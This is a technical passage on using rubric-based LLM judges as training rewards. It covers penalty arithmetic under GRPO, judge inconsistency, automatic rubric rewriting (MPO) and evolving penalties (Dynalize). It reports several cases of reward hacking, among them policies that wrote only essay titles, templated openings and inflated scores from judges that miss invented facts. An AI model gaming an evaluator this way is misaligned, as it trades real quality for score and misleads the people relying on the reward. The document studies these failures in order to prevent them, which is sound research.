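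Summary A still has a positive advantage, so the update still reinforces it, including the false claim, but less strongly than before. Deducting $d$ points from one answer in a group of $G$ lowers its lead over the group mean by $d(1 - 1/G)$. Here the 2-point penalty cuts A's lead by 1.5 points, from 2.25 to 0.75. A 3-point penalty would bring A down to the mean, and only a larger one would make the update discourage it. The 2-point penalty may still work over many groups, because the policy will also write equally good summaries without the claim, and those will score 2 points higher. If the claim appears mainly in the policy's best summaries, 2 points may be too little.

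Summary D's advantage became more negative even though its distance from the mean shrank, because the standard deviation shrank proportionally more. Dividing by the standard deviation can also erase the difference between a small penalty and a large one. If 15 answers in a group of 16 score 10 and the other has a single fault, that answer's advantage is −3.87 whether the penalty is 1 point or 3. The variant of GRPO that omits this division preserves the difference.

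### How much overall scores move

Holistic scores change for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou et al., 2025) tested five models that scored answers from 1 to 5 using a written description of each level. Listing the descriptions in a different order, or replacing the numerals with letters or Roman numerals, altered roughly 16% to 28% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the change and the test set, and up to 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The judges ran at temperature 0, which largely removes random choice of tokens, so the shifts came mainly from the prompt changes. Most shifts were small, and GPT-4o's scores moved by about a third of a point on average in the worst case, but a one-point change is enough to reorder answers that are close in quality.

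Coarse scales cause a different problem. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge's 1-to-5 scores with its choices between two answers shown side by side. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the two conflicted on 23.3% of pairs, including pairs where the scores tied but the judge preferred one answer. The researchers then asked for scores on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Conflicts fell to 14.9%. Averaging helps because the judge may output a 4 both when its probability is split between 4 and 5 and when it is split between 3 and 4, but the weighted averages differ. A penalty list can also be too coarse. Deductions of 3, 2 and 1 produce only seven possible totals, and using probabilities instead of hard verdicts would separate many of the ties.

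The endpoints of a scale also affect the scores a judge gives. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the range of possible scores while keeping the answers, the criteria and the judge (GPT-5-mini) the same. They converted all scores to a 100-point scale and counted how often an answer's score differed by more than 10 points from its score on a 0-to-5 scale. With a range of 6.2 to 7.2, this happened for 64.8% of the answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The judge tended to use round numbers. Across six benchmarks, its most common score in that range was 7.0, which converts to 80, while on the 0-to-5 scale it gave a full 5 in 78.9% of cases.

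Kim and colleagues then added an instruction to give the stated maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer. Large disagreements on MATH-500 fell from 64.8% to 3.2%, whereas only listing the permitted scores reduced them to 25.4%. These results are for a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, which is not a realistic choice for training. On an ordinary 0-to-10 scale, the disagreement was only 4.8% without the added instruction. The experiment still supports fixed deductions in one respect, because they define what earns the maximum. An answer with none of the listed faults scores 10, and the judge never has to choose a number.

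The same instruction reduced disagreement much less on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which judges rate the overall quality of the reply, from 97.1% to 71.6%. "Fully correct" has a clear meaning for a mathematics problem, but a judge told that the best possible reply is "excellent" must still decide what that means. A list of faults could define it, provided the list covers what matters.

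For GRPO, these percentages probably overstate the problem, because lowering every score in a group equally has no effect. An uneven shift does matter. If a group scores 100, 100 and 60, lowering the 100s to 80 halves their lead over the third answer without changing the order. Kim and colleagues studied evaluation rather than training, and measured shifts in individual scores, not changes in the ranking of answers to the same question.

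### Evidence from additive prompts

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used an early additive judge prompt to train Meta's Llama 2 70B on its own judgments. The model wrote four answers to each question, scored them, and trained on pairs of its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Under the prompt, an answer could earn up to 5 points in steps, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering the basics usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expert quality with nothing superfluous.

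Before settling on the additive prompt, the researchers tried an older one that also had five points but described them as quality levels to choose from. The judge for both was a version of the model with no special training in judging. It put two answers in the same order as human raters 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt and 26.6% of the time with the older one. A rate so far below half probably reflects frequent ties, which can't match a strict human ranking, more than a tendency to prefer the worse answer.

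This large difference is in accuracy rather than consistency, and the experiment doesn't isolate addition as the cause because the two prompts also described quality in different words. With the additive prompt, the judge added up the points itself, and each criterion largely presupposed the previous one, so the criteria worked more like levels on a scale than separate checks. The scores still varied between calls, and Yuan and colleagues averaged three of them. With the same prompt, training the model on examples of good judging raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

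*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later adopted the prompt for its judge, but the prompt's format didn't guarantee consistent preferences. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) followed Yuan and colleagues' recipe with a smaller model, Mistral-7B. They compared the preferences the model expressed as a judge with those implied by how much training had raised the probability of each answer. The two disagreed on about half of the pairs, as often as they would by chance. They disagreed almost as often on pairs the model had just trained on, which suggests that its verdicts as a judge had changed from one round of training to the next.

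The Teaching Monster Challenge, a 2026 competition in which AI systems made teaching videos for a specified learner, subtracted points for specific faults. Its judge, which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, screened 1,612 videos from 77 teams in the preliminary round (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge*). It scored four dimensions: accuracy, teaching logic, fit to the learner, and presentation. Each score started at 4.0. Some deductions depended on severity, so a video lost 1 point for leaving out one core concept and 1.5 for leaving out several. Others depended on a count, such as 0.3 points for each uncorrected scientific error, up to 2 points. Bonuses could add at most 1 point, and the score was clipped to between 1 and 5.

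The organisers had the judge score a subset of the videos three times. The median standard deviation of the overall score for the same system and topic was 0.14 points, which is small on a 1-to-5 scale. A judge using deductions can therefore score consistently, but we don't know how much of that consistency comes from the deductions, because the organisers didn't run a holistic judge on the same videos.

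None of these studies trained one policy on fixed deductions from a base score and another on a holistic score from the same judge. The closest comparison in training is by Gunjal and colleagues, who found that the overall score produced better policies than the weighted checklist. They didn't measure how much either reward varied between calls, so the checklist may have been more consistent even though it produced worse policies. The case for using deductions in training therefore rests on the arithmetic and on evidence from evaluation.

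### Ties, ceilings and double counting

A floor creates ties among bad answers. With a 3-point deduction for each invented fact, a summary with four of them and a summary with nine both score 0, so removing five errors doesn't raise the score. Early in training, every answer in a group may score at the floor, which makes all their advantages zero. A developer can lower the floor, make the deductions smaller or cap the total deduction for repeated instances of one fault. But a cap also creates ties, because once a fault reaches it, further errors of that kind don't lower the score.

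As the policy learns to avoid the listed faults, more answers reach the ceiling of 10. If 1% of answers contain a listed fault, and faults occur independently, about 85% of groups of 16 will contain none, and the policy will learn nothing from them. In most of the remaining groups, only one answer will have a deduction, and it will get the advantage of −3.87, so one false alarm from the judge has a large effect.

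One criterion in the Teaching Monster rubric penalised videos that were mostly calculation, with little explanation of the concepts. It rarely distinguished between videos, since fewer than 1% lost points for this. Among the ten best systems, the judge recorded something under the criterion for 99.7% of videos, almost always favourably, so it gave nearly all of them the same credit.

If a judge only subtracts penalties, a model can also score well by writing very little. An empty meeting summary has no invented facts or padding, so it loses only 2 points, for the missing decision. It scores 8, ahead of C and D and level with A after the edit. The Teaching Monster judge partly avoids this problem by starting below the maximum and leaving room for bonuses. OpenAI's rule-based rewards avoided it by adding the score from the rules to a separate helpfulness score.

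If two criteria cover the same defect, an answer loses points for it twice. In the summaries, an instruction to penalise irrelevant detail would overlap with the penalty for padding, so a digression would lose points under both. Sometimes designers intend this. Four items on the Teaching Monster rubric, including missing content and shallow explanation, count against both accuracy and teaching logic, because the organisers thought that these weaknesses would inevitably harm both. A video that omits several core concepts therefore loses 1.5 points on each criterion, which lowers its overall average by 0.75 rather than 0.375.

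One of the organisers' own test systems may show the drawback of this choice. It retrieved an existing human-made video for each request instead of generating one. The judge gave it 2.12 for accuracy and 2.47 for logic, mostly because its videos missed part of the requested topic, not because they contained errors. Human raters preferred its videos to those of the second-ranked competitor in six of nine comparisons, and to those of the fifth-ranked in eight of nine. The samples are small, but the rubric seems to have penalised incomplete coverage more heavily than viewers would have.

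### Dropping criteria the judge can't apply

The variance formula treats every $p_j$ as known. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, estimated how reliable each criterion was during training. For each question the policy wrote 16 answers, and the judge checked every answer against every criterion five times. If $q_g$ is the probability that the judge credits answer $g$, the variance of a single verdict splits into two parts:

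$$\text{Var}(v) = \text{Var}(q_g) + \mathbb{E}\big[q_g(1 - q_g)\big]$$

The first part comes from stable differences between answers, which the policy can learn from. The second comes from the judge scoring the same answer differently across calls. You can't separate the two with only one call per answer. If the judge credits eight of 16 answers, those eight may be better, or its scores may be random.

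Averaging $K$ verdicts divides the second part by $K$. Let $\phi$ be the share of a single verdict's variance that comes from stable differences. The corresponding share for the average is

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1 + (K - 1)\phi}$$

With five verdicts, $\rho_K$ is 0.56 for a criterion with $\phi = 0.2$ and 0.36 for one with $\phi = 0.1$. The method fits a statistical model to the verdicts and keeps a criterion if $\rho_K$ is sufficiently likely to be at least one half. It drops the other criteria from the reward for that question, and the remaining criteria keep their relative weights.

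More than 40% of the criterion signals on HealthBench were unstable. Dropping them raised the HealthBench score of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 46.2% to 49.7%, and that of a 30-billion-parameter policy from 69.7% to 74.3%. The baseline, an ordinary checklist reward, also averaged repeated verdicts, so the gain came from removing criteria rather than from extra calls to the judge. Going from five verdicts to seven made little difference. The advantage over the best competing method was largest when the judge was allowed the least reasoning, which fits the idea that the filter removes the judge's noise.

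A developer who applied such a filter to penalties would need to exempt the serious ones. If only one summary in a group invents a fact, and the judge catches it in one call out of five, the penalty for inventing facts could look like noise. Yin and colleagues' method lets developers protect chosen criteria from removal and keeps any criterion for which it has too little evidence.

### Longer lists make judges more lenient

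In the worked example, adding a fourth penalty left the verdicts on the first three unchanged, but it might change them if the judge reads all the rules in one prompt. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations, using up to 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Each judge checked the rules one at a time in separate calls, and also the whole list in a single call. Breaking any rule counts as breaking the list, so the two methods should agree. With two rules they disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, and with all 57 on 40% to 80%.

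Part of this increase may come from errors accumulating across the rules. If a judge wrongly reports each rule as broken 1% of the time, 57 independent checks will produce at least one false report in 44% of conversations. But the verdicts on individual rules also changed. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules received significantly different verdicts when they appeared in the full list, and nearly all of the changes were towards leniency.

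In one of Liao and colleagues' published examples, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the model replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked all 57 rules.

When the judges were required to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the others. Adding up the deductions in code therefore wouldn't have removed this inconsistency, because the individual verdicts had already shifted. Requiring a verdict on each rule reduced the inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two. Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to agree with its own separate verdicts cut its inconsistency rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to include explicit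 priorities and exemptions also helped.

The most direct remedy for a penalty list is to ask about each fault in its own call, but checking 16 answers for 10 faults then takes 160 calls instead of 16. A precaution that takes fewer calls is to keep the list short and, after adding a penalty, check saved answers again for the old faults. Liao and colleagues didn't train any policies with these judges as the reward, so the effect on a policy is still unknown, but it would depend on which faults the judge overlooked. If the judge missed invented facts but still caught padding, summary C would score 10 and overtake B at 9, and the policy would learn to invent facts rather than pad.

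Nor did they have a correct verdict for each conversation, so some of the separate verdicts may have been too strict.

### Consistent and wrong

A judge that never notices invented facts has $p_j = 0$ for that fault and adds nothing to the variance. To see the error, a developer needs to know whether the fault is really there. Let $t_j$ be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Before clipping, the average score is then too high by

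$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} d_j (t_j - p_j)$$

Suppose a summary contains an invented fact and the judge catches it 10% of the time. With a 3-point deduction, the score is 2.7 points too high on average. Averaging five judge calls reduces the variance this deduction adds from 0.81 to 0.16, but the average error is still 2.7 points.

This kind of error is worse for training than noise. Random errors help an answer in one group and hurt a similar answer in another, so they largely cancel over many updates, but a judge that consistently misses a fault rewards the policy every time the fault recurs.

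Making a judge more consistent can make it less accurate. Yin and colleagues also tried greedy decoding, in which the judge always picks the most probable next token. The judge's verdicts became more stable, but their agreement with human experts was more than 15% lower than with random sampling and high reasoning effort.

The Teaching Monster judge was consistent too, and it separated the weak videos from the rest, but its average scores for the ten best systems ranged only from 4.47 to 4.66. When 59 human raters compared those systems' videos in pairs, their ranking had almost no correlation with the judge's (−0.17). The raters ranked the judge's top two systems eighth and tenth, and the eventual winner was fourth in the judge's ranking. Lin and colleagues found that the judge and the raters used broadly the same criteria, such as coverage and fit to the learner, but the judge gave the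 best systems almost identical marks even on those. The same problem would arise in training if a policy's answers had all become about equally good, because small, repeatable differences in score would determine which answers were reinforced.

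## Rewriting the rubric automatically during training: Meta Policy Optimization on essays

Meta Policy Optimization (MPO) uses a second language model to rewrite the judge's rubric at regular intervals while training continues. A person correcting the rubric by hand would have to pause the run, read the highest-scoring answers and write the new criterion. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) introduced MPO in *Toward Evaluative Thinking* and tested it most thoroughly on essays. They compare the policy to a student, the judge to a junior instructor who marks the student's work, and the rewriting model to a senior instructor who checks the marking.

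### How a rewrite works

The judge receives one writing prompt, one essay and the current rubric. The rewriter receives a description of the task, a random sample of the essays written since the last rewrite, and the judge's score for each. It also receives reference solutions if the dataset has them.

The rewriter first analyses each sampled essay separately, criticising the judge's score and the criteria behind it. In one case, the prompt asked for an essay arguing that the US Drug Enforcement Agency does more harm than good. The policy's output was a statement that it was ready and a request for the instruction, and the judge gave this 3 points out of 5. The rewriter concluded that the essay was missing and deserved 0 for following the task, for content and for argument.

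The second step, refinement, turns each analysis into a revised rubric. The rewriter can add criteria, lengthen the descriptions, give an example for each level and change the number of points. In response to the missing essay, it proposed a 10-point scale for how well an essay addresses the task. Full marks required the specified word count, and an essay far below that count would get 0.

Each sampled essay produces its own revised rubric, so the third step merges the rubrics into one. The rewriter removes repetition, keeps to a word limit and checks that the points add up. The judge uses the merged rubric until the next rewrite.

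The analysis instructions include a question about whether a score is inflated but none about whether it is too low. Some of the tightening that follows is therefore built into the method.

### The essay experiment

The policy was a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. The judges were Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the rewriters came in the same two sizes. Kim and colleagues collected 26,013 training prompts from sources such as English exams, a set of persuasive essays and the Reddit forum Change My View. They trained the policy on these prompts once with PPO, in batches of 64. The rewriter revised the rubric after every 10 batches, or 640 essays, and did so 40 times in a run.

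The researchers trained other policies with judge prompts that stayed fixed. One was MPO's own starting prompt, a few lines asking for a score from 0 to 5. Another was a long expert-written rubric from a 2012 essay-scoring competition. The third was a prompt that GPT-4o had refined repeatedly before training, using a tool called AutoPrompt.

Each policy then wrote essays for 4,096 new prompts, and GPT-4o compared them in pairs. The paper's text gives a total of 10,000 comparisons, while its results table lists 2,000 between the MPO policies and 5,000 between MPO and the fixed prompts. The researchers converted the outcomes into Elo ratings, which come from chess. On the usual scale, the predicted chance that policy $A$ beats policy $B$ is

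$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with different units.

| Judge's prompt in training | 32B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by MPO (72B rewriter) | 1168 | 1244 |
| Fixed, expert-written | 1084 | 706 |
| Fixed, MPO's starting prompt | 984 | 1111 |
| Fixed, refined beforehand by AutoPrompt | 970 | 1050 |
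| No training | 794 | 889 |

With the 32B judge, MPO's lead of 84 points over the expert rubric means GPT-4o would prefer MPO's essay about 62% of the time. It would prefer MPO's essay to the starting prompt's about 74% of the time. With the 72B judge, the starting prompt was the best fixed prompt, and MPO would beat it about 68% of the time.

Ratings from different columns aren't comparable, because the ratings within each column average 1,000. The same untrained model gets 794 in one column and 889 in the other, probably because the second includes a very weak policy that nearly all the others beat.

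Kim and colleagues also compared the four combinations of judge and rewriter sizes. Enlarging the rewriter raised the ratings more than enlarging the judge did, although the paper concludes that the judge's size mattered most. Moving from a 32B to a 72B rewriter added 32 points with the small judge and 52 with the large one. Enlarging the judge added 12 points with the small rewriter and 32 with the large one.

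Another comparison used a prompt that two of the researchers had developed over more than 60 training runs for earlier work. They had revised it whenever the same small policy found an exploit, and adjusted it to agree better with human scores. MPO still scored higher, by 145 points with the 32B judge and 61 with the 72B judge. If those ratings reflect real quality, a single automatic run did better than dozens of runs of the kind of manual editing described earlier.

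### A policy that wrote only titles

The policy rated 706, which was trained with the expert rubric and the 72B judge, hacked its reward. It often wrote only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility", and the judge frequently gave these titles 4 or 5 out of 5. GPT-4o rated the trained policy well below the untrained model. Two repeat runs also failed, but they used the same random seed, so they add little independent evidence.

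The expert rubric already covered this fault. It reserves the lowest ideas mark for writing too brief to establish a focus, and it caps the language mark for papers of two or three sentences. The judge evidently didn't apply those rules to a bare title. The 32B judge, with the same rubric, produced the best of the fixed-prompt policies in its column, so using a larger judge didn't prevent the fault here.

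The policies trained with MPO went through similar phases, producing bare titles, very short answers and essays in Chinese. Kim and colleagues report that rewriting the rubric corrected these failures and training recovered. This is the paper's strongest result, because telling a title from an essay isn't a matter of taste.

It's less clear that the rewriter's fixes stay in the rubric. The word-count rule proposed after the missing essay isn't in the final rubric published from one run, although the surrounding sentences are almost identical. If the rule and that rubric come from the same run, a merge or a later rewrite dropped the rule.

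### How one rubric changed

That published rubric comes from the run with a 32B judge and a 32B rewriter. It began as a short prompt that told the judge to focus on the "discourse" aspect of the text.

| | Start | After 1 rewrite | After 40 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Overall quality | Addressing the task, evidence, counterarguments, structure, depth, language | The same six |
| Levels for each criterion | 0 to 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
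| Maximum score | 5 | 30 | 60 |

Most of the change came in the first rewrite. By the fortieth, the descriptions were longer and the examples had changed, but every criterion still had six described levels, each now worth twice as many points. Across all the essay runs, the researchers found most of the meaningful changes in the first 5 to 10 rewrites. They suggest replacing the fixed schedule with one that responds to training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) does this by updating the rubric-writing model when rewards stay bunched together and going back to updating the policy when the rubric stops improving.

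The rubric contradicted itself from the first rewrite to the last, despite forty rounds of automatic review. In the final version, an essay that answers counterarguments weakly fits the descriptions for both 6 points and 0, while an essay that ignores counterarguments gets 2. A judge could follow this rubric faithfully and reward a policy for not mentioning the other side. A person reading the rubric carefully would probably have noticed the contradiction.

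The rubric also picked up material from the essays the rewriter happened to sample. After the first rewrite, its examples are about US policy towards Iran, and by the end they are about student debt. Another final rubric, with nine criteria, gives 10 points for historical context and 15 for analysis of impact, and includes a warning against calling the cement company CEMEX a sugar producer. The policy's instructions allow stories as well as essays, and many of these points would be hard to earn with a story. *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites rubrics more cautiously, clarifying ambiguous criteria without changing their core meaning.

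### Why the rising reward says little

The nine-criterion rubric has a maximum of 125 points, compared with 5 for the starting prompt. Suppose an essay gets 3 out of 5 at the start and a later essay gets 60 out of 125. The raw reward has risen twentyfold, while the share of available points has fallen from 60% to 48%. The later essay isn't necessarily worse, because the later rubric is stricter.

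Kim and colleagues plot both the raw reward and the reward divided by the current maximum. Dividing corrects for the wider scale but not for the stricter criteria. For a fairer comparison, they used several saved rubrics to score 1,000 test essays from successive versions of one policy. Scores generally rose during training, and the same essays scored lower under later rubrics than under earlier ones. These results are better evidence of progress than the training curve, but they show progress only by the standards of the judge that supplied the reward.

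The researchers trained the policy on the raw scores because larger differences gave a stronger signal. But PPO's learned prediction of the reward lags behind changes to the rubric, so after a jump from a 5-point to a 30-point scale, almost any essay can look better than expected unless the training code rescales the rewards. A wider scale also weakens any fixed penalty for drifting from the original model. Part of MPO's advantage might come from these larger rewards, and a fixed rubric with scaled-up scores would have been a useful control.

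A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the scale in advance. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria once the policy has mastered them, but every revision keeps the same number of criteria and the same maximum score for each. The reward always runs from 0 to 1, and the system rescores the same answers with the new criteria before it updates the policy.

### How far to trust the ratings

GPT-4o rated the essays, and Kim and colleagues report no human comparison. GPT-4o is at least from a different model family than the Qwen judges, but language models share preferences. A rubric that another model has expanded 40 times may describe what language models rate highly in an essay, as the first checklists in Meta's *Aligning Autoresearch* did for paper sections. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) found that even without training, when a model revised its essays using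 a model evaluator's feedback, the evaluator's scores could rise while human scores fell.

The comparison with the prompt from 60 training runs is hard to interpret. That prompt scored only the flow, organisation and balance of an essay, and its designers had adjusted it towards human scores. MPO's rubrics also rewarded evidence and counterarguments. GPT-4o may have preferred MPO's essays because they were better argued, or because its preferences differ from the human raters'.

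On summaries of US legislation, the result depended on the evaluator. The MPO policy's summaries shared more words with human-written ones than did those of the policy trained with AutoPrompt's rubric (ROUGE-1 scores of 48.0 and 45.9). GPT-4o ranked the AutoPrompt policy higher, at 1149 against 1079. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may favour policies trained on a rubric it helped to write. Such a bias can't explain MPO's lead on essays, where the AutoPrompt policy did badly.

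The best human evidence for MPO comes from moral dilemmas posted on Reddit. The MPO policy was trained on a judge's scores for the quality of its reasoning, and the community's verdicts played no part in the reward. It agreed with those verdicts in 68.6% of 4,736 cases, compared with 63.8% for the fixed starting prompt. However, the researchers describe the verdicts as imbalanced, so a policy can gain accuracy by giving the more common verdict more often. In the run's final rubric, every sample answer under the first three criteria concludes that the action was right, even the samples for the lowest marks. After the first rewrite, every sample had concluded that it was wrong. Such a rubric could shift the policy's verdicts without improving its reasoning.

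Elo ratings can also miss faults that show up only across many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one policy had a high rating from a reference judge even though 94% of its answers opened with the same line. Someone comparing two essays at a time has little reason to penalise a repeated opening. MPO's rewriter would probably miss it too, because it analyses each essay separately and the merging step combines only rubrics.

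The policy in every experiment had 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges and rewriters were at least 20 times larger. A large model can easily detect that a small one has written a title instead of an essay. If the policy were as capable as its rewriter, its exploits would be subtler, and the rewriter might miss the same ones as the judge. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small policy. They chose it partly because it had room to improve and larger ones wouldn't fit on their hardware.

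For essays, MPO also has no check outside the two models that could show a rubric revision was a mistake. The manual cycle checks each edit against human labels on new answers. MPO could do the same by testing a merged rubric on a small human-labelled set before the judge uses it.

### Criteria drawn from the policy's current answers

Other methods keep the existing rubric and add criteria for each prompt, based on how the policy's answers to it differ. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) started from rubrics people had written for each prompt. At every training step, OpenAI's o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It wrote new criteria for differences the rubric didn't cover, about eight per prompt after duplicates were removed.

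A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way won 55.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, against 46.4% with the human-written rubrics alone. After correction for answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for a good part of the improvement. Criteria drawn from single answers gave a win rate of 48.1%, which supports the idea that models can more easily name a difference between two answers than a fault in one.

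Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used evolving rubrics to train *DR Tulu*, an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. A second model reads all of DR Tulu's answers to a question and its search results, then adds criteria to the rubric for new strengths and faults. One such fault is copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look precise. The system then drops any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps those with the widest spread of scores. The initial rubric, written from a web search, stays in use throughout training.

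The evolving criteria improved average benchmark scores by up to 2 points over the initial rubrics alone. The system drops criteria on which all answers score the same, which keeps the list short but also removes penalties that have worked. Once the policy stops copying, the penalty for copying no longer separates the answers, so the system removes it. If copying returns, the rubric-writing model has to identify it again.

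*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, goes further by training the model that writes the criteria. For each group of eight answers, this model writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5, and a separate judge applies them. Part of its own reward measures how well the criteria split the group:

$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_{m} w_m \, \bar{v}_m (1 - \bar{v}_m)}{\sum_{m} w_m}$$

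Here $w_m$ is the weight of criterion $m$ and $\bar{v}_m$ is the share of answers that meet it. A criterion gets the most weight when half the answers meet it. But reversing every verdict would rank the worst answers highest without changing the weight, so the weight doesn't show whether a distinction is useful or harmful. The researchers therefore also apply the new criteria to a separate list of answers with a known ranking, and reward the model for reproducing that ranking. MPO doesn't have a test like this.

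An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with these criteria won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 58.5% for one trained on fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. The evaluator was again a language model, though a second one gave consistent results. WeChat has since put a model trained this way into its search service. In a live test, people searched more and used the service for longer than with the previous production model. This test measured people's behavior, but it compared two whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics.

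All of these methods depend on differences between answers. If every current answer opens with the same line, a criterion against that line gives them all the same score, and DR Tulu's system would discard the criterion. Rezaei and colleagues' method could still detect the habit because it compares current answers with those of the original policy, which may not open that way.

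## Adding penalties as exploits appear: counseling and story writing

Dynalize looks for habits that recur in a policy's responses across many prompts, such as a stock opening line, and penalises them during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested it on policies that counsel patients and write stories in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Dynalize leaves the main score unchanged and only adds or drops individual penalties, whereas MPO rewrites the judge's whole rubric.

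The main score comes from a preference reward model. Every few steps, an LLM reads some of the policy's answers and describes a fault that the reward model seems to favor. An LLM judge then checks every new answer for the faults described so far, and the reward drops by half a point for each one it finds.

### How a penalty joins the list

At training step $t$, answer $y$ to input $x$ gets the reward

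$$R_t(x, y) = s(x, y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in P_t} v_j(x, y)$$

Here $s$ is the reward model's score, $P_t$ is the list of penalties active at step $t$, and $v_j$ is again the judge's verdict on fault $j$, 1 or 0. Every fault carries the same penalty, so a garbled sentence is penalized as much as a wordy one.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with a half-point lead should win about 62% of comparisons, so one half-point penalty cancels a modest preference. If the reward model overrates a habit by 0.8 points, an answer with that habit still gains 0.3 points after the penalty. The researchers used the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which preserves the size of the deduction.

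The list changes in a cycle:

1. Every 5 training steps, the system samples 32 of the previous step's 512 rollouts, two from each of 16 groups.
2. GLM 5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reads them along with their reward-model scores and the current penalties. Labels show which answers scored above their group's mean.
3. GLM 5.2 describes a fault in the high-scoring answers, and cites the answers that show it. The fault must appear in at least two groups, which means under two different prompts.
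4. A second call compares the proposed penalty with the active ones and rejects it if one of them already covers the fault.
5. At most one new penalty joins the list, and it applies from the next batch of rollouts. The system drops a penalty when no sampled rollout triggers it.

Training continues while GLM 5.2 works, so a slow, capable model can do the reading. The judge is a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which checks each rollout for all the active penalties in one call. Using a single call keeps inference costs down, but the list of penalties tends to grow during training, and Liao and colleagues found that judges become more lenient when they check many rules together.

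Baldo and colleagues point out that opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless unless most replies open that way. GLM 5.2 can detect the repetition because it reads answers to 16 prompts. The judge receives only one reply and the conversation before it, so it can't detect overuse. It has to penalise every instance, which pushes the model towards never saying "Okay" rather than saying it at a natural rate.

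### Results over 200 steps

The researchers trained the same policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, separately for each task. For counseling, they first gave it an extra round of clinical fine-tuning. The counseling prompts came from 10,000 samples of real, anonymised conversations, and the policy had to write the next reply. Sword Health had trained the reward model on preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations.

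For stories, the researchers used 12,414 prompts and a public reward model from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025). The model was trained on pairs of stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, with the more upvoted story in each pair counted as the better one.

To measure quality, Baldo and colleagues used two benchmarks that were not part of the reward. In *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), also from Sword Health, a model counsels simulated patients and a judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five aspects. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, the policy writes 96 stories, a judge scores them on 22 criteria, and the result is converted to a scale from 0 to 100. GLM 5.2 was the judge for both.

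| | Counseling, reward model only | Counseling, Dynalize | Stories, reward model only | Stories, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average benchmark score, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark score at step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. For stories, the reward model ended up scoring the policy that did worse on the benchmark 1.26 points higher than the other. With a gap that size between two stories, the reward model would predict that the worse policy's story wins about 78% of the time.

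A developer with a good benchmark could have stopped the ordinary run at its peak. Dynalize's late average is above that peak by 0.15 points for counseling and 1.9 points for stories, which is less than the gap between the two methods' late averages. But stopping early means giving up on further training, and Dynalize's peaks are higher still. Each condition was a single run, so some of these differences may be chance.

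About half of the counseling gain comes from one of MindEval's five aspects, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated or templated phrasing. Its late average was 2.52 without penalties and 3.66 with them, while the gains on the other four aspects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Many of the penalties target this kind of writing. They also often target length, which the MindEval judge had guidelines about too. Dynalize therefore improved the counseling most where its penalties applied most directly, with smaller gains in clinical accuracy and in how well the policy responded to the patient.

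GLM 5.2 had also written the penalties, so it might have favored replies that followed its own rules. Baldo and colleagues had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate the same conversations. Their late averages favored Dynalize by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2. A bias specific to GLM 5.2 is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, though all three models could share a bias.

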